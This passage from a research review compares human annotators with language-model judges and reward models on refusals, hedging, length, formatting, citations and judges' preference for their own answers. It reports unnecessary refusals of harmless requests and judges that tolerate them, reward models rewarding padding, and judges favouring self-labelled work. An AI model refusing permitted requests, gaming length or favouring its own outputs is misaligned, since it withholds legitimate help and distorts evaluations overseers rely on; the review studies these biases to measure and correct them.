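| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% | 50% / 47% / 3% |

The judges declared far fewer ties than users did, which raises all of their win rates. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama, while technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27%. So the gap between users and judges remains for ethical refusals but mostly disappears for technical ones.

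Pasch also ran a regression that controls for both responses' length and similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. As normal answers won only 36% of users' votes, a drop of 32 points is close to the largest possible. A technical refusal lowered the chance by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more. Llama's penalty for technical refusals was 9 points larger than users', so Pasch's conclusion that users and judges don't diverge on these refusals is only true of GPT-4o.

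These differences would affect reward model training. If a reward model's only input were whether a response is an ethical refusal, training on users' votes would produce a penalty of roughly 1.8 points for refusing, compared with about 0.5 points for GPT-4o's labels and about 0.8 for Llama's.

The classifier may be a weak point. One person labelled the 3,500 responses used to train and test it, and it correctly classified 88% of those held out for testing. But only 41% of the hand-labelled responses were normal answers, compared with 87% of the full dataset. If the classifier mistook just 1% of the normal answers for ethical refusals, those errors would make up about a third of that category. Such errors make refusals look more popular with every annotator than they are. They can't easily explain why users and judges disagree, because both labelled the same pairs.

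Punishing technical refusals can teach the assistant to make things up. If a user asks for the current gold price and the assistant has no internet access, the honest response is that it doesn't know, but an annotator might prefer a made-up price, perhaps without checking it.

### What a single score for refusing hides

In the 2024 Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, refusing had a strength of −0.05, or about 5 more losses than wins per 100 pairs. The rates Pasch reports imply a similar value, −0.04, for users in his sample. The next table splits this value by type of refusal, expressed as losses minus wins per 1,000 pairs in the whole dataset.

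| Type of refusal | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 23 | 10 | 16 |
| Technical | 19 | 21 | 27 |
| Both types together | 42 | 31 | 43 |

Llama's overall results for refusals were almost identical to users', but only because it judged ethical refusals more favourably than users did and technical refusals less favourably. The close match is also partly a coincidence, because users often chose ties, which lowered their figures. Still, a study that combined the two types of refusal could easily conclude that Llama treats refusals as people do.

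### Which refusals users forgive

An earlier analysis of the same votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), found that when users compared an ethical refusal with a normal answer, they chose the refusal only 4% of the time.

Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects unsafe text, flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to an ethical refusal. The others often asked for things like lighthearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. They did better on requests for something illicit (15%) and worse when the tool flagged violence (5%), a category that excludes illegal content. Users seem more willing to accept a refusal to help with a crime than a refusal to write a violent story.

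The wording of a refusal also matters. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point higher chance of winning. Longer refusals have more room for reasons and alternatives, and people generally prefer refusals with both to a bare denial, according to the user studies reviewed in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which analysed 3,200 responses, found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts the blame onto the user. If users still react as the Arena voters did, they like this kind of refusal least.

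### Newer judges and smaller gaps

Wedgwood and colleagues found the same pattern in two of three newer judges, though the gaps were smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5's win-rate difference for fulfilling a potentially sensitive request was about 4 percentage points lower than people's, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were closer to people's. For fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests, Claude's and GPT-5.1's differences were both about 6 points lower than people's, and Gemini's was again closer.

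Nobody has run the older and newer judges on the same refusals, so we can't conclude that judges have moved towards users since GPT-4o, which differed from users by about 20 points in the regression on Arena votes. Wedgwood and colleagues measured features that an autoencoder found, and a description such as "fulfils a sensitive request instead of refusing" fits those features only approximately, so pairs without a clear refusal could dilute the effect. Their human labels also came from three datasets, only one of which was Chatbot Arena.

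Judges don't always favour the more cautious response. On questions from Reddit's legal advice forum, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured responses that pointed to external resources, a mild form of refusal, while Reddit users rated them highly. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs from this forum and one for academics, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Either their preferences are close to opposite or an error reversed many of the labels, in which case the finding could be backwards.

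### Admitting limits

Li and colleagues included "admit limits" among their 29 properties of a response. It was among people's three least preferred properties in all nine groups of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo ranked it in the bottom three in only two groups, creative writing and prompts with an unclear intent. People disliked it most on unsafe prompts and in conversation, which includes chitchat and value judgements.

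On unsafe prompts, the dislike of admitted limits is probably mostly a dislike of refusals. A model that declines such a request often does so by describing what it can't do as an AI, and the regression has no separate property for refusing. The two dislikes therefore can't be counted as separate findings. The same applies to the data from Findeis and colleagues, where acknowledging limits and refusing both had a strength of −0.05, because many responses probably do both.

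Conversation is a better test, because a model can mention that it is an AI without declining anything dangerous. A user who asks for its favourite film may not want to hear that language models don't watch films. Similarly, in the Obi-Wan Kenobi case from *JudgeProfile*, people preferred the response that stayed in character, but most judges didn't. Among the three newer judges, the preference against such responses seems specific to Claude, the only one with a negative win-rate difference for responses that express a personal stance or identity without mentioning AI limitations.

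### Hedged answers

It is much less clear whether people and judges differ over hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers that were identical except for an added phrase of doubt or confidence. The phrases came from *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues' study of how models use such language and how it affects users' trust. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

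In one experiment, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions. The table shows how often it picked the correct one.

| Judge | No hedging | Only the correct response hedged | Only the incorrect response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
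| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

All five judges marked down hedged responses, but the more capable ones did so much less. Some of the effect could come from clumsy wording, because adding confident phrases, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", also made judges slightly less likely to choose the correct response. For GPT-4o, the drop was 2.4 points with added confidence and 5.0 points with added doubt.

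The effect can be much larger when the difference in quality is less obvious. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses, the figure fell to 22.8%.

The study's claim that people don't share this bias is weaker than it sounds. Nine people used a reference answer to mark answers as correct or incorrect. Three saw 100 plain answers, three saw the same answers with expressions of confidence added, and three saw them with expressions of doubt added. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively. On the full set of 2,000 such answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the answers expressed doubt, so the people were clearly better than GPT-4o at ignoring it. But the accuracy of GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B also changed very little on this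 task. More importantly, someone can mark "I'm not sure, but it's 53" as correct and still prefer a response that just says 53.

Arena voters tended to choose the more confident response, although assertive responses can also hide errors. The classifier that Pasch used had separate categories for disclaimers, which mention a concern or limitation and then attempt the task. A technical disclaimer, such as saying that nobody can know Real Madrid's next lineup for sure before predicting one, is close to a hedge. It lowered a response's chance of winning by 9 points with users, 6 with GPT-4o and 12 with Llama. Ethical disclaimers lowered it by 6, 5 and 11 points. Users therefore penalised both kinds of disclaimer more than GPT-4o did, but less than Llama did.

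The newer evidence is also mixed. All three judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested favoured responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over those that embrace flexibility or uncertainty, while people had the opposite preference. But someone who prefers flexible advice about changing careers doesn't necessarily want more hedging about facts. The dataset also left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, where hedging matters most.

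None of these studies tests whether annotators reward doubt when it is justified. An assistant should hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong, so the ideal annotator would penalise "I'm not sure" before an answer the assistant should know and reward it before a guess. The study that added phrases to answers did so whether the answers were right or wrong, so it can detect a general dislike of hedging but can't show whether an annotator would teach a model to hedge at the right times.

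### Safety training or the interests of other people

Pasch suggests that judges tolerate ethical refusals because developers trained them to be safe, so they treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour. He doesn't test this, and the judges may instead be accounting for harm to people other than the user. The Arena voter wrote the prompt and wants an answer. If the request is for a convincing phishing email, the people who might receive it would benefit from a refusal, but they don't get to vote. A judge that takes their interests into account could be right to disagree with the user.

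Arena voters are also an unusual group to ask about refusals, because those who write risky prompts presumably want an answer more than most people would want them to get one. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a study of the platform's votes, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled users' decisions to write risky prompts together with their choices between responses, since refusals can affect both.

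But concern for other people can't easily explain all of GPT-4o's tolerance, because most of the refusals came on prompts that the moderation tool didn't flag. Ignoring ties, users chose the refusal in about 11% of comparisons on those prompts. If GPT-4o had done the same, it would have had to choose the refusal in essentially every comparison on flagged prompts to reach its overall rate of 38%. On the same assumption, Llama would have had to choose it in about 80%. It is more likely that both judges also accepted refusals of fairly harmless requests. However, the tool misses some harmful prompts, and the calculation assumes that the judges declared ties equally often on flagged and unflagged prompts. Pasch reports separate results for the two kinds of prompt only for users; the same split for the judges would settle the question.

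The judges' instructions are further evidence that their tolerance of refusals comes from training. Pasch used the prompt by Zheng and colleagues, whose list of factors doesn't include safety. A refusal should do badly on most of the factors it does include, such as helpfulness, so the tolerance probably didn't come from the prompt. Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini also differed from each other on the same pairs, and other people's interests don't explain those differences because they were the same for each judge. Those interests also seem irrelevant when a chatbot says that it has no favourite film.

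Li and colleagues found that alignment training left most models' preferences largely unchanged, which seems to contradict the idea that this training created a new preference for refusals. But their measure compares all 29 weights at once, so it could stay high even if one or two changed a lot. The result also comes from 2023 models. Comparing a model's verdicts on refusals before and after safety training would be more informative.

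People's tolerance of refusals depends on what they are asked to judge. When Anthropic's crowd workers compared responses for harmfulness, they consistently favoured evasive ones. These workers didn't need the answers themselves. Arena voters had a reason to want the answers and weren't told to consider anyone else. Some of the gap between users and language-model judges may therefore come from the voters' role, and third-party human annotators might differ less from the judges.

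## Length, formatting and thoroughness

People and model judges both tend to choose longer and better-formatted responses, and in ordinary response pairs they differ mainly in how strong this preference is. The most direct comparison comes from MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues calculated the strength of 40 traits for each group. The table shows the five traits on which the groups differed most, with two sets of labels for each group of people.

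| The response... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

For every 100 pairs, the more verbose response had 38 more wins than losses with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 more with non-experts, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences for formatting, formality and bold text are larger, at 3 to 5 per 100 pairs, but still small. Suppose one response in every pair were more verbose, and a reward model's only input were which one. Training it on the non-experts' labels would give the more verbose response a bonus of 0.78 points, and training it on GPT-4-Turbo's labels would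 give it 0.80. Replacing the non-experts with GPT-4-Turbo would therefore hardly change how strongly training encourages verbose responses.

No other trait differed by more than 0.06 between any two groups. Rare traits, such as refusing to answer, always have small strengths, so people and the judge could still disagree about them without producing a larger difference.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judge may follow simpler heuristics than people do, and non-experts simpler ones than experts, so that simple traits explain more of their choices. Alternatively, the human labels may be noisier, which would shrink all of a group's strengths by the same proportion. The experts' strengths are roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the judge's for every trait except formality, so noise could account for much of the gap between them. It can't explain the non-experts' strengths, which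 are about 97% of the judge's for verbosity but about 74% for formality. If the non-experts' labels are noisier than the judge's, their underlying preference for length may be stronger than the judge's.

### Tasks where people prefer short responses

Votes on Chatbot Arena show similar preferences. These are the five most and least rewarded traits in the 10,000 conversations from 2024 that Findeis and colleagues analysed:

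| Most rewarded | Strength | Least rewarded | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Acknowledges limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

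The strength for verbosity in the Arena data is about half as large as in MultiPref. This difference between the two sets of human labels is therefore bigger than any gap between people and the judge within MultiPref. It doesn't prove that Arena voters care less about length, because the prompts and responses also differ.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, as three kinds of writing request from the Arena data show.

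| The response... | Professional emails | CVs and cover letters | Song lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| is more concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| uses more formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| uses more personal pronouns | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Voters tended to prefer more concise emails, the reverse of their usual preference. They also preferred less formal emails, although they wanted formality in a CV or cover letter. Each task makes up only a small part of the 10,000 conversations, so the values for individual tasks are less precise than the overall ones.

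A judge that rewards length and formality on every prompt would disagree with people about many emails. Findeis and colleagues had no judge labels for the Arena data, so they couldn't check whether judges adapt to the task. In *JudgeProfile*, most judges preferred the long, formal version of the email about a contract, while people narrowly preferred the short one, which hints that judges may not adapt.

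### Adding words without adding much content

People's preference for longer responses also reverses when the extra length is mostly padding. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, the human majority chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. The gap was similar when the edit added jargon, with people choosing the more technical version 20.9% of the time and the reward models 47.5%. But when the edit added structure, such as a list, the reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

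The three judges in the same study differed from people most often on length and vagueness. So the gap between judges and people is almost zero in MultiPref but large when researchers manipulate length directly.

The two results are compatible if people want information rather than length. In ordinary pairs, the longer response usually contains more information, so a person looking for information tends to choose it. In the edited pairs, the longer version mostly gives the same information in more words, so the same person chooses the shorter one. A model that has learned only that longer is better will choose the longer version in both cases. If people do want information rather than length, human labels on ordinary pairs are also a misleading guide to their preferences, because a reward model trained on those labels can't easily separate the effect of length from that of content.

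The reward models could have learned such shortcuts from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from that data. When only one response was structured, it was labelled as the preferred one 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models ended up with almost no preference for or against jargon. They did not learn how much people dislike unnecessary jargon, perhaps because technical language in ordinary pairs often comes with a more expert answer.

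To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on new pairs in which the losing response had been made longer, vaguer or more technical.

| Quality added | People chose it | Reward models before | After | Fall in disagreement with people on individual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 45.2% | 3.6 points |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | about 23% | 15.1 points |

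The training worked well for jargon. For length, it made the reward models choose the longer version much less often, but it barely increased their agreement with people on individual pairs. They seem to have learned to penalise length in general without learning which longer responses people like.

### Broad, concrete and formal responses

A response can also look thorough without being specific. Each vagueness pair compares a broad answer with one of similar length that covers a single point in more depth. In one pair, the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarification questions. Most annotators chose the response that discussed particular kinds of language model and how researchers adapt them. The reward models gave a higher score to the one that had eight broad headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little detail under each.

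The reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of the vagueness pairs, and the judges also chose it much more often than people did. However, the human raters were some of the researchers, who regarded a preference for vague answers as a clear flaw. Other readers might sometimes want the overview, especially if they are new to a topic.

This finding seems to conflict with Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that newer judges favour concrete structures and measurable processes, while people lean towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. But the two studies contrast "concrete" with different things. Someone asking about a career change might get either a plan with monthly targets or advice to stay open to unexpected opportunities. The plan is more concrete in Wedgwood and colleagues' sense, even if every step in it is vague. Both results could arise because judges favour responses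 that look organised, although nobody has tested this.

A second content feature contrasts responses about personal growth, challenge and resilience with responses about emotions, empathy or spirituality. People and all three judges tended to prefer the second kind, but each judge's preference was stronger than people's, by at least seven percentage points in win-rate difference. Length doesn't explain these gaps, because the estimates control for it.

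Wedgwood and colleagues found that users of a Reddit forum for academics preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. This fits the pattern for emails, but the labels in the Reddit data may be reversed.

### Scientific answers and their citations

Citations can also make a response appear thorough. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) compares people with four open-weight judges on answers to scientific questions. The first dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 pairs labelled by 102 researchers, with answers from 23 models. The second, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable pairs, labelled by a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators, with all answers from the same two models.

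The table shows regression estimates of how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its advantage on one quality grows by one standard deviation and the other qualities stay fixed. Values in italics are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Dataset and quality | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: length | *−1.2* | 10.1 | 11.1 | 9.4 | *0.0* |
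| SciArena: content the other response lacks | 4.2 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| SciArena: citation diversity | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| SciArena: number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | *1.4* | *−0.4* | −12.8 |
| ResearchQA: length | 21.4 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 5.9 | *2.0* |
| ResearchQA: citation diversity | 11.7 | 7.8 | 8.8 | *4.4* | *0.3* |
| ResearchQA: number of citations | −6.5 | *0.7* | *1.5* | *−0.7* | *−2.3* |
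| ResearchQA: mismatched citations | −10.1 | *0.1* | *−2.3* | *0.4* | *1.2* |

Citation diversity measures how evenly a response spreads its citations over different sources. A response that cites one paper ten times has a diversity of 0, while one that cites ten papers once each has a diversity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3. People in both datasets preferred responses with fewer but more diverse citations.

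In SciArena, three of the four judges clearly favoured longer answers, but people didn't. All four judges also rewarded diverse citations and additional content more than people did. In ResearchQA, which has similar questions, people favoured longer answers more than any judge did, so judges don't always reward length more than people do.

Part of the difference may come from the regressions. For SciArena, Hou and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so that a generally better model that also writes long answers wouldn't create a spurious preference for length. They didn't do this for ResearchQA. If one of its two models usually wrote the longer answer and was also better in other ways, the 21.4 points would include the effect of those other advantages. But the judges' estimates have the same weakness, so this doesn't explain why the estimate for people is higher. Hou and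 colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, the way they worked and the responses they compared could all contribute.

Skywork is the exception among the judges, and Hou and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers trained it specifically to evaluate responses. Such training can't be enough on its own, because the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were also trained to evaluate responses, on a dataset from Skywork's developers, and they chose padded responses far more often than people did.

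Mismatched citations, shown in the last row of the table, may matter more than length for the reliability of scientific answers. A mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that is never cited in the text. People penalised these heavily, but none of the judges penalised them significantly. People could also open the cited sources, whereas the judges saw only the response text.

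The judges did penalize some other problems with references. Hou and colleagues altered one response's reference list in each ResearchQA pair and measured how far the judges' preference for that response fell. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered it by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But for every judge, a wrong year in the past lowered it more than a year in the future, even though a future year is obviously impossible. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The reference list evidently affects the judges' preferences, but not in a way that reliably tracks whether the citations are valid.

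### Removing length from a score

Telling the judge to ignore length is the simplest remedy, but it seems to do very little. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction for the SciArena pairs, each of the four judges gave the same verdict as before in 97% to 99% of cases.

A better-tested method leaves the judge alone and corrects its verdicts afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4-Turbo judge compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4-Turbo. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

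$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{length})}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The first term is the overall difference in quality between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second depends on how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's. Its tanh function flattens out, so lengthening an already long response has little effect. The third accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

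Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the predicted win rate, ignoring the prompt term, is σ(−0.5 + 0.61), or 53%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.5), or 38%, so the model appeared slightly better than the baseline only because its response was longer.

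To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Original win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% / 18.3% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 23.7% / 23.2% |
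| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 15.7% / 24.4% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 30.3% |

Before the correction for length, one sentence in the prompt could nearly triple GPT-4-Turbo's score. The correction removed most of this effect for GPT-4-Turbo and all of it for Mixtral, but much less of it for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining effect may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something important.

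The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking of 38 models closer to the one from Chatbot Arena votes. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that voters rewarded length less than the judge did. If they had rewarded it as much, removing length from the judge's scores should have made the two rankings less similar. However, the models that lost the most from the correction were open models trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues think that developers may have optimised such models for the benchmark. The gap between the judge's and voters' preference for length could therefore have been smaller on other models.

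Human votes also need correcting if the aim is to measure substance alone. Findeis and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena has addressed this in its rankings. Its operators described an adjustment for formatting, called style control, in August 2024 and another for sentiment in April 2025. Dubois and colleagues published their comparison before either adjustment, so their human ranking still included any preference voters had for style.

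### When a longer response is better

Length control can remove real differences in quality along with length bias. If a model's longer responses win because they include a step that the baseline leaves out, the regression attributes at least part of that advantage to length, and setting the length term to zero removes that part. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) splits a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is the amount of information in a response. The paper's experiments suggest that length influences judges through information mass.

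On this account, a judge that picks a longer response is often rewarding the information in it, which can be reasonable, though more information isn't always better. In SciArena, with length held fixed, extra content raised a response's chance of winning by 4.2 points with people and by 9 to 18 points with the judges. People may value extra content less because they have to read it. Hou and colleagues similarly say that citations can add to a reader's mental effort.

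The value of thoroughness therefore depends on what the reader needs. In the bread example, the storage tips help someone who wants to keep a loaf fresh but distract someone who only wondered about the chemistry. The four headings add little for either reader. A preference label on the original two responses can't separate the effect of the tips from that of the headings, but a researcher could remove the tips from response B, keep the headings and ask annotators to compare again. If they still prefer B, they are rewarding its format. If they now choose the plain answer, they wanted the tips, and a length correction would have treated a real improvement as bias.

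## Judges' preference for answers from their own model family

A judge may often pick its own family's responses because they are better, not because it is biased, so researchers test for self-preference against one of two baselines. With a human baseline, a judge shows self-preference if it picks its family's responses more often than people do on the same pairs. With a quality baseline, it shows self-preference if it picks them more often than a known correct answer or an independent grader would justify.

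Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used the human baseline. They had eight early models judge Chatbot Arena pairs that included their own responses, and measured

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people picked it}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people picked it})$$

GPT-4 had the highest bias. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but in only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other response, for a bias of 0.52. In one pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own response.

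But people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, and when votes are this uneven, a few mistaken ones can make an accurate judge look biased. Suppose GPT-4's response is truly better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote for the worse response 8% of the time. They would then vote for the other model's response in 122 pairs, but it would be better in only 46 of those. A judge that is always right would agree with people in 38% of these 122 pairs and in 99.5% of the rest, so its measured bias would be 0.62, higher than GPT-4's.

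The quality baseline avoids this problem when a question has a correct answer. For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement from the score a judge gives its own response. But the gold judgement usually comes from other language models, so the method counts any preference they share with the judge as quality.

### GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's responses

Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, that response fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request that the other response refused on safety or ethical grounds. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of the gap.

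Refusals may explain very little of the 12-point gap. GPT-5.1 disagreed with people on 30% of all pairs. If it disagreed equally often on pairs with one OpenAI response, then in every 100 such pairs it preferred the OpenAI response when people didn't about 21 times, and the reverse happened about 9 times. The refusals would account for about 5 of the 21, but refusals could also account for some of the 9. Across the whole dataset, GPT-5.1 also rewarded fulfilling such requests less than people did, so if OpenAI's models complied more often than others, that should have made the gap smaller.

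Something else must therefore explain most of the gap, but it doesn't have to be self-preference. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with each other on about 82% of pairs and with people on only about 70%. If Claude and Gemini also chose OpenAI's responses more often than people did, the 12 points would mostly reflect a preference shared by all three judges. Wedgwood and colleagues don't report how often Claude and Gemini chose those responses. They also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, so the data can't show whether OpenAI's responses were better.

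### Do strong judges favour themselves for good reason?

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Judges that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, but they also judged more accurately. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, it was right 96.6% of the time.

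That figure makes strong models look like better judges than they are, because a judge that had the correct answer in 95% of the pairs would also be right 95% of the time if it always picked its own. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Weaker judges generally did so less often. Strong judges are therefore usually right to favour their own answers, but they are bad at noticing when those answers are wrong.

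A judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one because it can't solve the problem and finds any plausible wrong answer convincing, rather than because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 60% chance of being better than the correct one, and another model's wrong answer a 50% chance, only the difference of 10 percentage points counts as self-preference.

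| Judge and task | Average probability given to its own inferior response | Excess over another model's inferior response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
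| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The results barely changed when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Some large models still showed self-preference clearly above the baseline, but strong models make few mistakes, so their estimates rest on few questions.

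The distinction matters less for training than it seems, because a judge that accepts every model's wrong answers equally still produces wrong labels.

Having the judge reason before its verdict may reduce this preference. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first made judges pick their own wrong answers less often, and that models trained for long reasoning picked them least often. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more after reasoning.

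### Recognising one's own text

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which of two news summaries they had written, and separately which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90% with 500 training examples. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

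This correlation is suggestive, but fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could push both scores towards the extremes. The study also had no human ratings of the summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues retested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same two news datasets, both models gave other models' inferior summaries a higher chance of winning than their own. So the original models, at least, showed little self-preference that recognition could explain.

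Telling a judge who wrote a text has a clearer effect. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapping the authorship labels on two summaries reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on one dataset but had no clear effect on the other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences, so its selections contained none of its own writing. The models then rated all the selections on a scale of 1 to 7.

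When selections had no labels indicating their source, GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher than others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Most of these differences reflected the quality of the selections. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for quality and each judge's severity and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. When labels were added, selections described as "your own selection" scored about 4.9 and those attributed to "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

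Judges favour work they are told is theirs. Hiding the author's name removes this effect, and preference labelling normally hides the name. But the experiment deliberately removed writing style, so it can't rule out that judges favour their own style in ordinary responses.

### Familiar text

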